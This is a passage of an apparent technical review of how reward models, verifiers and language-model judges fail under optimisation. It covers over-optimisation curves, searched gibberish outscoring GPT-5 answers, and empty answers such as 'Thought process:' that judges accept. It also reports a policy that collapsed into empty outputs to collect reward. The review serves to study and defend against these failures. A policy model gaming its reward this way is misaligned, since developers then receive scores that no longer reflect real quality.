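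A fixed rate of false approvals doesn't by itself make accuracy fall as the number of samples grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a verifier that only accepts or rejects solutions, with the final answer picked at random from those accepted. With few samples, accuracy is nearly as high as with a perfect verifier. With many, it reaches a ceiling, which in the example would be 2/2.01, or 99.5 per cent. Accuracy falls only if the verifier ranks some wrong solutions above the right ones and the user always takes the top one.

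Voting among the top solutions should therefore help. With 3,200 samples, the example has about 64 right solutions and rarely more than one wrong solution that fools the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by letting the top 3 to 5 solutions vote on the final answer when they had 100 samples, and about the top 30 when they had 3,200. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that picking the highest-scored of 128 solutions was, on average, more than 10 points less accurate than a vote weighted by the scores.

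Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the rise and fall for scores that vary continuously. Suppose the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves with means m_r and m_w and standard deviations s_r and s_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right solutions have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread, the best wrong solution catches up with the best right one at about

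n* = exp[(m_r − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_r)²)].

For example, mean scores of 1.73 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively, give an n* of about 400. Such a verifier ranks a random right solution above a random wrong one 83 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't show that performance falls beyond n*. If both standard deviations were 1, more samples would always help.

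Yano and colleagues then used several reward models (models trained to score responses, usually from people's preferences) to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, and the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. Because these reward models were general-purpose rather than verifiers trained on each generator's solutions, unfamiliar input may have caused some of the variation, though the formula doesn't require unfamiliar input.

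Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled solutions. When n is large, its accuracy depends on the very top of the score range, which small samples seldom reach. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this accuracy is determined, for a given problem, by the verifier's ROC curve, which shows the shares of right and wrong solutions scoring above each threshold. It also proves that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many.

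This kind of error is especially likely on hard problems. If a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a verifier accepts every right solution and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 91 per cent of the accepted solutions are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked approved solutions, and the share of false approvals rose with the number of attempts needed to get an approved solution.

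### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall for general instructions. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared pairs of responses from a language model, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then selected responses with a small model and scored the selected responses with the gold one.

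With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

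As an illustration, suppose the curve also described the 2021 verifier, with its peak at n = 400. (The fit was to gold scores, not to the share of problems solved.)

| n | Divergence in nats | Gain as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 98% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 3,200 | 7.1 | 96% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 83% |

Performance falls gradually after the peak, and 100 samples already give nearly all the benefit. Cobbe and colleagues generally used 100 for this reason.

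Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than its exact equation. For reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to earn higher scores, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work by Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Beirami and colleagues' correction to the divergence formula also affects the horizontal axis, since Gao and colleagues used that formula to compute divergence, but the correction should be small for long responses, which seldom repeat.

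### Shift or selection

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to distribution shift. In their account, stronger selection takes the winning responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where its score predicts quality less well. They reason that if the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the reward model's score, only more slowly. A fall therefore requires a different kind of noise or another cause, which they expect to be distribution shift.

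The formula from Yano and colleagues makes the first option more plausible. If wrong solutions have more variable scores than right ones, the noise depends on quality, and accuracy can fall even if the distribution of candidates stays the same.

We could still call the change from candidates to winners a distribution shift, of up to 5.0 nats at n = 400, but its size doesn't determine whether selection fails. If no solution repeats, a scorer that ranked solutions by an arbitrary number computed from their letters would shift the distribution by the same 5.0 nats and, on average, leave accuracy unchanged. A perfect verifier that broke ties with that number would shift the distribution just as far and find a right solution whenever there was one. The 2021 verifier differs from both in which solutions it overrates.

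For best-of-n selection, "distribution shift" is mostly another name for selection. The term adds something only if it means that the verifier overrates certain solutions because its training included too few like them. In the 2022 experiments, more training data improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, which fits this claim. Larger reward models trained on the same data also had a smaller β, so the amount of data isn't the only cause. A more direct test of the claim is to add the overrated solutions to the training data.

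### Labelling convincing wrong answers first

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this with harder problems and a generator based on GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled each step of a solution up to the first mistake. For most of the project, they were given the solutions with wrong final answers that the current verifier scored highest. These are hard negatives, and the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new labels between ten rounds of collection. The filtered data contain about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

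The resulting verifier selected correct answers to 78.2 per cent of the test problems. It outperformed both majority voting and a verifier trained on final answers, by a margin that widened as the number of samples per problem increased (up to 1,860). The improvement can't be attributed to the hard negatives alone, because the step labels also gave the verifier more information about where each solution went wrong.

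Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit of hard negatives in a separate, smaller experiment where the large verifier, rather than people, labelled the solutions. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four fifths of the training set were the wrong solutions it scored highest, and the rest were the highest-scored solutions that remained. Training on these was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on random samples, judged by best-of-500 accuracy. This estimate compares the slopes of fitted lines, and the largest such training set did slightly worse than its line predicted. Retraining the small verifier between rounds was unstable and did not improve results.

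The verifier needed more examples of the solutions it overrated, but those examples came from the generator's ordinary output, so random sampling would also have supplied them, though more slowly. The experiment doesn't show whether hard negatives delay the point where accuracy starts to fall.

The method also produced very unbalanced labels. In the main phase, only 13.2 per cent of the labelled solutions were correct, and Lightman and colleagues considered the data unsuitable on their own for training a verifier on final answers. The step labels were less unbalanced, with 74.1 per cent of steps correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead creates wrong solutions deliberately, using symbolic checks to control where the first error occurs. Like the rule-made summary errors, these errors may not resemble those a generator makes by itself.

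Verifiers can also tolerate some unfamiliar input. On 234 recent mathematics and science exam questions, the step-trained verifier chose the right answer from 100 samples 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the verifier trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for majority voting. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a verifier on the output of an 8-billion-parameter model and used it effectively with a 32-billion-parameter one.

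### Steering the generator

Selection shifts the distribution further when a verifier chooses among continuations during a solution. If it picks the best of 4 at each of 8 steps, each choice can make a continuation up to 4 times as probable, so a complete solution can become up to 4⁸, or 65,536, times as probable as it was without selection. The divergence is at most 8 × 0.64, or about 5.1 nats, which is about the limit for picking the best of 400 whole solutions. Later steps also continue from text the verifier has already selected, so the candidates no longer follow the generator's original distribution.

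*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* notes that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can grow during such a process until standard methods fail badly. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search outperformed plain repeated sampling when there were few samples, but lost its advantage as the number of samples increased. The loss was greater on difficult problems and on problems unlike those in training. Unfamiliar problems therefore seem to make selection errors worse, though some of that effect could come from their difficulty.

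Reinforcement learning removes the n-fold limit. Each update starts from a generator that earlier updates have changed, so training can eventually make outputs common that the original generator would almost never write. Distribution shift can therefore be a real cause of failure here, rather than another name for selection. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more from the original generator than best-of-n did for the same improvement. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step verifiers can still be gamed when used as rewards, and proposes programmed checks instead, but it argues this from their design rather than from experimental results.

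If shift is the cause, collecting new labels as the generator changes should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. The gain comes entirely from the β term, which they attribute to shift, and new labels would not reduce the ordinary selection of noise. They left testing this prediction to later work.

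## Reward models given meaningless text

Reward models learn from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses (usually both written by language models), and a record of which response a person or another model preferred. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot, called the policy at this stage, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This training can take the policy far from its original output, so it matters how the reward model scores text unlike its training data.

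### The pairwise loss

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. The standard loss is

L = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, as before. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B three times in four, and let Δ be r(x, A) − r(x, B). The average loss on this pair is −0.75 · log σ(Δ) − 0.25 · log σ(−Δ). It is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.75, which makes Δ equal to log 3, or about 1.1. In general, the ideal difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one response to the other.

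Like COMET's ratings, these odds don't depend on how often a generator writes either response, so a response doesn't score higher just for being improbable.

The loss contains only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If a string of gibberish appears in no comparison, the loss doesn't contain its score, so the string is like sentence D.

Training a reward model on comparisons between fluent responses doesn't teach it that fluency is good. Suppose the score is the sum of a helpfulness term and a fluency term. If both responses are equally fluent, the fluency terms cancel, so training determines neither the size nor the sign of that term. The loss therefore doesn't require the model to score nonsense low, though it may do so anyway because reward models usually start as pretrained language models.

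### Searched and random gibberish

In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. These ranked first and sixth on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out the better response. For each one, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy, with the reward model's scores as the only feedback. They altered the connection between the policy and the reward model so that the reward model received meaningless sequences of tokens from the start.

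The evaluation used 100 prompts, with eight attacking responses to each, and compared the results with answers from GPT-5 and with 2,048 random tokens.

| | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Mean score, random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Mean score, searched gibberish | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Random tokens outscoring GPT-5 | 0% | 1% |
| Searched gibberish outscoring GPT-5 | 98% | 98% |

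The winning sequences were repeated fragments of several languages, pieces of code and reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that ordinary text never uses.

If unfamiliarity alone raised the score, random tokens should have done well too. They almost always lost, unlike the random text that the 2019 discriminator scored above real writing, and it took a search to find nonsense that these reward models scored highly. This matches the "improbable" half of result Q in the worked design, where random edits rarely succeed and chosen ones usually do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the searched gibberish was very repetitive and the random tokens weren't. Repeated random fragments would have been a closer control.

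The high scores were also typical of the attackers' output. At the start of training, that output scored about −17 with the Llama reward model and −15 with the Qwen one. The averages then rose over about 1,500 steps, with 512 responses scored at each step. By the end, even the lowest-scored of the eight responses to a prompt averaged 32.16 with the Llama model, nearly twice the score of GPT-5's answers.

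When Zhang and colleagues cut the winning sequences from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the Llama model's score fell from over 30 to about 7. They conclude that the weakness depends on length. But the search optimized the scores of whole responses, not shortened ones, so the drop doesn't show that long text is especially vulnerable.

The study reports no test of whether gibberish that fools one of these reward models also fools the other. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between three larger reward models, using mostly readable responses. It found weak transfer for attacks on a Skywork model and none between two Nemotron models from NVIDIA. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, one Nemotron model to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the other to text without punctuation. These attacks resemble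 the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues found in image classifiers, which exploit flaws particular to one trained model. But the three reward models differed in size and training data, so chance differences between training runs may not explain these results.

### Two reward models that disagree

Bukharin and colleagues found these weaknesses by training a policy to write responses that one reward model scored above the usual level and another scored very low. They counted an attack as successful if the first reward model scored the response higher than an alternative that judges thought better. With human judges, the attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against the Skywork model and 83 and 79 per cent of the time against the Nemotron models. An older attack, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time.

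In a more controlled experiment, the two reward models had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed that set the data order. A larger "gold" reward model judged the responses, as in the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues. For all 128 test prompts, the policy found a response that its target reward model scored above average and the gold model scored far below the normal range. The training data can't have firmly determined the scores of these responses, because training on the same data in a different order could produce a much lower score. The attack searched for disagreements, though, so its success doesn't show how common they are.

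Disagreement between the two reward models was a good sign of low quality only for the attacking responses, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.70. For ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so penalising a policy whenever two reward models disagree would add mostly noise while the policy still writes normal text.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response labelled preferred and one produced by the attack labelled rejected. They trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Each round included a new search, so the reward model had learned more than how to recognise old examples. But every search was of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether the model would resist a different kind of attack.

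Retraining slightly raised accuracy on the original RewardBench, from 83.29 to 83.99, and policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Adding more than about 1,000 attacking examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The method also misses any error that both reward models share. Zhang and colleagues left retraining on their gibberish to future work, so we don't know whether it would be as effective.

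### REFORM

A reward model can also help find its own mistakes, as in REFORM, the method Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. REFORM starts with the 5 per cent of training pairs that have the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these influence the reward model most. For each pair, a policy trained on the same preferences generates a new response that should count as good. It chooses each token from its five most likely, favoring those that lower the reward model's score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, generates a response that should count as bad, favoring tokens that raise the score.

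The method keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair. In one example, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.21, while two answers that explained how to carry one out scored 3.28 and 2.08. The method then adds the new pairs to the original data with the intended labels, which no person checks, and trains a new reward model on everything.

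The training set for helpful answers grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and the one for harmless answers grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10 per cent. Five per cent of the pairs would produce that increase if the method kept both new responses every time, so it may have discarded fewer candidates than the description implies.

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter the preferred responses in the test pairs. It made them wordier, put harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They measured how much less often the reward model chose the preferred response after these changes. REFORM reduced this drop on average, but did slightly worse on capitals.

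The paper calls these alterations out-of-distribution, which is true relative to the original training data but less so relative to the data REFORM adds. The paper's examples of generated failures include odd capitals, wordiness and misspellings, which are three of the four kinds of alteration in the test. These failures came from the reward model's own errors and were not added to match the test. Even so, the gains are weak evidence about unfamiliar failures, and results on odd capitals were slightly worse even though the added data contained some.

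Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on the other, or by three and about nine of the 512 test pairs. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch, because training the old one further on the new pairs alone cut its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.51 per cent, close to chance.

REFORM also trains the reward model to keep scoring a good answer highly when it is misspelled or padded, which could be harmful elsewhere. Bukharin and colleagues instead train reward models to give strange text low scores. If raters dislike padding, a padded answer should score lower, but the robustness test counts that lower score as an error.

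### Attacks left out of training

The fairest test of retraining uses a kind of attack that the training didn't include. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model against different attacks and tested each version on all of them. For each of 100 prompts, they edited three rejected responses until one scored above the preferred response or the search reached 512 steps. "Simple edits" insert, delete or swap characters and words. "Gradient swaps" use the reward model's gradient to choose replacement tokens, as in the 2019 experiment. "Plausible swaps" use replacements that a language model proposes to fit the context. No version was trained on plausible swaps.

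The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Extra training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) |
| Simple edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) |
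| Several attacks combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) |

Training on simple edits gave some protection against gradient swaps, and vice versa. Even the combined training barely reduced the success of plausible swaps, but it made the search take about 70 per cent longer. The reward model's average accuracy on ordinary tests fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent.

Plausible swaps needed the fewest steps against every version, even though they are designed to keep the text natural. This is hard to explain if reward models fail mainly on improbable text. However, Tamber and colleagues don't report perplexity, and a response could become quite odd after 50 or more edits. Some edits might also improve a rejected response, such as by correcting a factual error, but the test would still count a higher score as a failure.

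Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response was a much weaker attack, raising the untrained version's score only 2.33 per cent of the time. Training on inserted sentences cut this to 0.03 per cent, while training on simple edits or gradient swaps left it at about 2 per cent.

Paraphrase training looks better in *reWordBench* (2025), which reports that teaching a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also helped with other kinds of alteration. It roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult group of test questions. The results may differ because *reWordBench* fixed its alterations in advance, whereas Tamber and colleagues searched through as many as 256 candidates at each step.

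### Keeping the policy close to its start

Developers usually don't let a policy pursue high scores without limit. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model which tolerates odd text does no harm in training, because the policy stays close to a starting model that doesn't write such text. In reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps it close. The policy π maximises

average score − β · KL(π, π₀),

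where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the divergence used for best-of-n selection, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

We can work out which policy does best. For a given prompt, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy and the divergence can't be negative, so the best policy is π* itself. Taking logarithms gives

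**log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.**

This model is the same as the one Deng and colleagues built from a generator and its discriminator, except that this one divides the score by β. When β = 1, the two have the same form, and the reply that a tiny probability outweighs a mistaken score works equally well for both. A β below 1 magnifies every error in the score.

The five-word edit lowered the passage's log-probability by about 69 nats and raised its score by 0.77. With β = 0.01, the rise in score counts for 77 nats, and the edited passage becomes about 2,000 times as probable as the original. The two are equally probable when β is about 0.011. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with β set to 0.01 and 0.02, but their values aren't directly comparable because they rescaled the scores first.

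The same calculation applies to the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers by 16.2 points on the Llama reward model. With β = 0.01 and unmodified scores, that lead offsets 1,620 nats, or about 0.8 nats for each of 2,048 tokens. Random tokens would average at least 11 nats each, so the penalty would outweigh the lead. Repetitive gibberish could average far fewer, because language models predict repetition well.

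A small average divergence from the starting model doesn't rule out occasional nonsense either. If a kind of nonsense has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ under the starting model, a policy could write it in about 5 per cent of its responses with a divergence of only 10 nats.

These calculations describe the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy writes, and a chatbot that starts out writing fluent text may never produce high-scoring gibberish. The attackers trained by Zhang and colleagues didn't have this problem, because the reward model received nonsense from the first step. Their result shows that gibberish can score highly, but not that ordinary training would find it.

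On meaningless text, evidence from ordinary training mostly supports the reply. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against a normal reward model for three times as long as it took to get the best results. Its responses met their strict definition of a successful attack for only 1 to 3 per cent of prompts. Many were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

Keeping the policy close to its starting model gives less protection against errors on fluent text. A response that repeats the prompt or leaves out punctuation may not be very improbable under the starting model, so the penalty for it can be small. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tamber and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with versions trained against several attacks. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the medium-strength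 version in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 42.6 per cent. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.02, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 per cent. If the penalty had been enough to prevent the harm, a more robust reward model should have made little difference, particularly at β = 0.02. Policies trained with the more robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the starting model.

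Best-of-n selection satisfies the reply more reliably, because its n-fold limit means that gibberish the starting model never writes can't win.

None of these limits apply when someone else supplies the text. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest using their reward model to rank content that people may have altered, and in that use no starting policy restricts what the model has to score. The same is true of a discriminator used to detect machine-written text.

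## Language-model judges: empty answers and attacked models

A judge is a language model that grades another model's output. In reinforcement learning, a judge can compare a policy's answer with a reference answer, and its verdict becomes the reward. In safety testing, a judge labels a chatbot's responses as harmful or harmless, so researchers can count how often attacks succeed.

Many judges are prompted, with no special training for the job. The developer writes instructions, adds the response, and takes the model's YES or NO as the verdict. Unlike a discriminator, which learns from positives and negatives chosen for its task, a prompted judge has only its instructions and its general training on a vast range of text. No single generator supplied its negatives, so the log density ratio doesn't describe its ideal score.

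It's also hard to tell what would count as a distribution shift for a prompted judge. Its training text contained many colons and uses of the word "Solution", but these were seldom complete answers for someone to grade. Its failures therefore only indirectly support the general claim that scorers fail on inputs unlike their training examples. The claim applies more directly to judges further trained on labelled responses, because these are discriminators, with correct answers as positives and wrong ones as negatives.

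### A training run that collapsed

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering from a failed training run that a language-model judge can accept empty answers. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B prompted to judge its answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94.26 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted about 90 per cent of its answers.

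The run penalised moving away from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the penalty cancels the reward only when an answer's log-probability has risen about 100 nats above its starting value. (Zhao and colleagues also normalised the rewards, which changes that number.) "Thought process:" is an ordinary way to begin an answer, and only stopping there is unusual, so the rise was probably far smaller than 100 nats. Ordinary training can also find such an answer easily, unlike the multilingual gibberish that fooled reward models.

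Whether a policy learns to produce empty answers depends partly on chance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment on a mathematics dataset in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### Blank spaces, colons and opening phrases

Zhao and colleagues then tested judges on ten answers with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each as the answer to every question in five datasets, about 18,000 questions. General-purpose judges were instructed to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive.

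The table gives false-positive rates in per cent. The first four columns of figures are for MATH, a set of 5,000 competition-style problems, and the last averages all ten answers and five datasets. The bottom three judges had further training as verifiers.

| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.4 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 80.6 |
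| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 35.9 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 32.2 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4 | 43.4 | 38.6 | 27.0 | 14.3 |
| General-Verifier | 66.8 | 8.3 | 55.2 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The trained verifiers generally did better than the two large open models, but General-Verifier was erratic. It accepted a blank space two-thirds of the time but almost never accepted "Solution". We might expect this if its training hadn't determined how to score empty answers.

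All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) still found the problem in a trained judge that was about 95 per cent accurate on regular responses. The judge accepted 15.1 per cent of responses with no final answer, or 11.5 per cent when a rule-based check was added.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

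Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's even on ordinary answers. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both accepted more than three quarters of the empty answers.

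Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution, ignoring the answer it should be grading. If so, its verdict is correct about the reference answer. This resembles target mismatch, but because the judge had no training question, the mismatch is with its instructions.

They tested this idea by leaving the question out of the prompt, so the judge saw only the answer and the reference. In a separate experiment, they kept the question but told the judge to reason step by step, and took a majority vote over five verdicts. The table shows average false-positive rates as percentages. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, AIME contains much harder competition problems, and the last two datasets cover many subjects.

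| Judge and prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, standard | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 51.4 | 62.3 |
| 72B, no question | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 50.1 |
| 72B, step by step | 95.5 | 81.0 | 38.1 | 5.3 | 34.5 |
| 7B, standard | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 15.2 |
| 7B, no question | 0.7 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 7B, step by step | 87.6 | 51.6 | 4.2 | 34.6 | 23.9 |

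When it wasn't shown the question, the 72-billion-parameter judge almost stopped accepting empty answers to mathematics problems. The answers were still empty and the judge's training was the same, so the unfamiliarity of an empty answer can't be the whole cause. On NaturalReasoning, the acceptance rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so the errors there must have another cause.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the smaller judge's rate from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent on school arithmetic but hardly changed it on the competition problems. This fits the suggestion from Zhao and colleagues, because a 7-billion-parameter model can solve most school problems and few of the harder ones. The multi-subject results fit it less clearly, since the rate fell sharply for one judge and rose sharply for the other. Results for the Llama judges also depended on the dataset. The experiment changed the prompt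 and added voting at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

A second study supports the view that the prompt matters. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, gave verifiers 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4 per cent of the answers made up of empty symbols, such as a single bracket. The prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told them to reject nonsense. The problems and symbols also differed, but 0.4 per cent is far below the 86.6 per cent for a colon on MATH.

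### The added negatives behind Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges, called Master-RMs, to resist empty answers. They started with data that Su, Yu and colleagues had collected during reinforcement learning for *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote four answers to each of 40,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B labelled each of the 160,000 answers by comparing it with the reference answer.

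To make extra negatives, Zhao and colleagues picked 20,000 of these examples and had GPT-4o mini solve the questions step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. A typical one is a statement that, to solve the problem, we need to find the median and the average of some donations. These negatives make up 11 per cent of the 180,000 training examples, and none matches a test input.

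The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted 0.1 per cent of the empty answers on average, and 2.9 per cent in the worst combination of answer and dataset. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8 per cent on average and 5.4 per cent in the worst combination.

Most of this resistance doesn't come from the added negatives. Multi-sub RM, the judge that Su and colleagues trained, has the same base model as the smaller Master-RM and the same 160,000 examples, but none of the extra ones. It already accepted at most 0.5 per cent of any empty answer on four of the five datasets. Su and colleagues had judged only the last line of each answer, so their data may already have included fragments without a result. The added negatives had room to help only on NaturalReasoning, where the false-positive rates, in per cent, were:

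| Empty answer | Without added negatives | With added negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| "Solution" | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| Colon | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Comma | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Full stop | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Chinese for "Solution" | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Japanese for "Solution" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spanish for "Solution" | 0.2 | 0.3 |

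"Let's solve this problem step by step." is close to the added negatives, since it is an English sentence that opens a solution. "Thought process:" and "Solution" are headings, but they also open a solution. The blank space, punctuation marks and foreign words are different kinds of input from the added negatives. We can't tell from the foreign words whether training on the added negatives helps against them, because Multi-sub RM already rejected them almost every time.

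The rate for the blank space fell from 11.5 to 0.1 per cent, and the rate for the colon fell from 11.0 to 2.9 per cent. On 5,000 questions, these falls are far too large to be sampling error. The added negatives therefore seem to have taught the judge something more general than how to recognise opening sentences, perhaps that an acceptable response has to contain an answer. However, each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

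Another possibility is that the 20,000 extra examples labelled NO made the judge more likely to reject any answer. The ordinary tests show little sign of this. Accuracy fell from 95.00 to 94.45 per cent on a public test of verifiers and rose from 82.50 to 84.40 per cent on a harder version. But these figures combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so there could still be a small shift towards NO.

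Zhao and colleagues looked for phrases similar in meaning to the known empty answers and found several that fooled GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step.", for example, fooled it on 50.0 per cent of the school arithmetic problems. They tried these phrases only on GPT-4o and didn't search for new empty answers that fool Master-RM.

Gupta and Joshi describe another method that was tested against a new search. Researchers trained a judge on deceptive tokens found by an earlier search, which cut the average number of false positives in a reinforcement-learning run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time. Adversarial training of reward models likewise removed much of the weakness but not all of it. Master-RM, according to Gupta and Joshi, has been tested only offline, on fixed sets of answers.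 They found only seven studies that tried a defence against this kind of error during reinforcement learning, each with one task or a few models.

### Further training that left a verifier exposed

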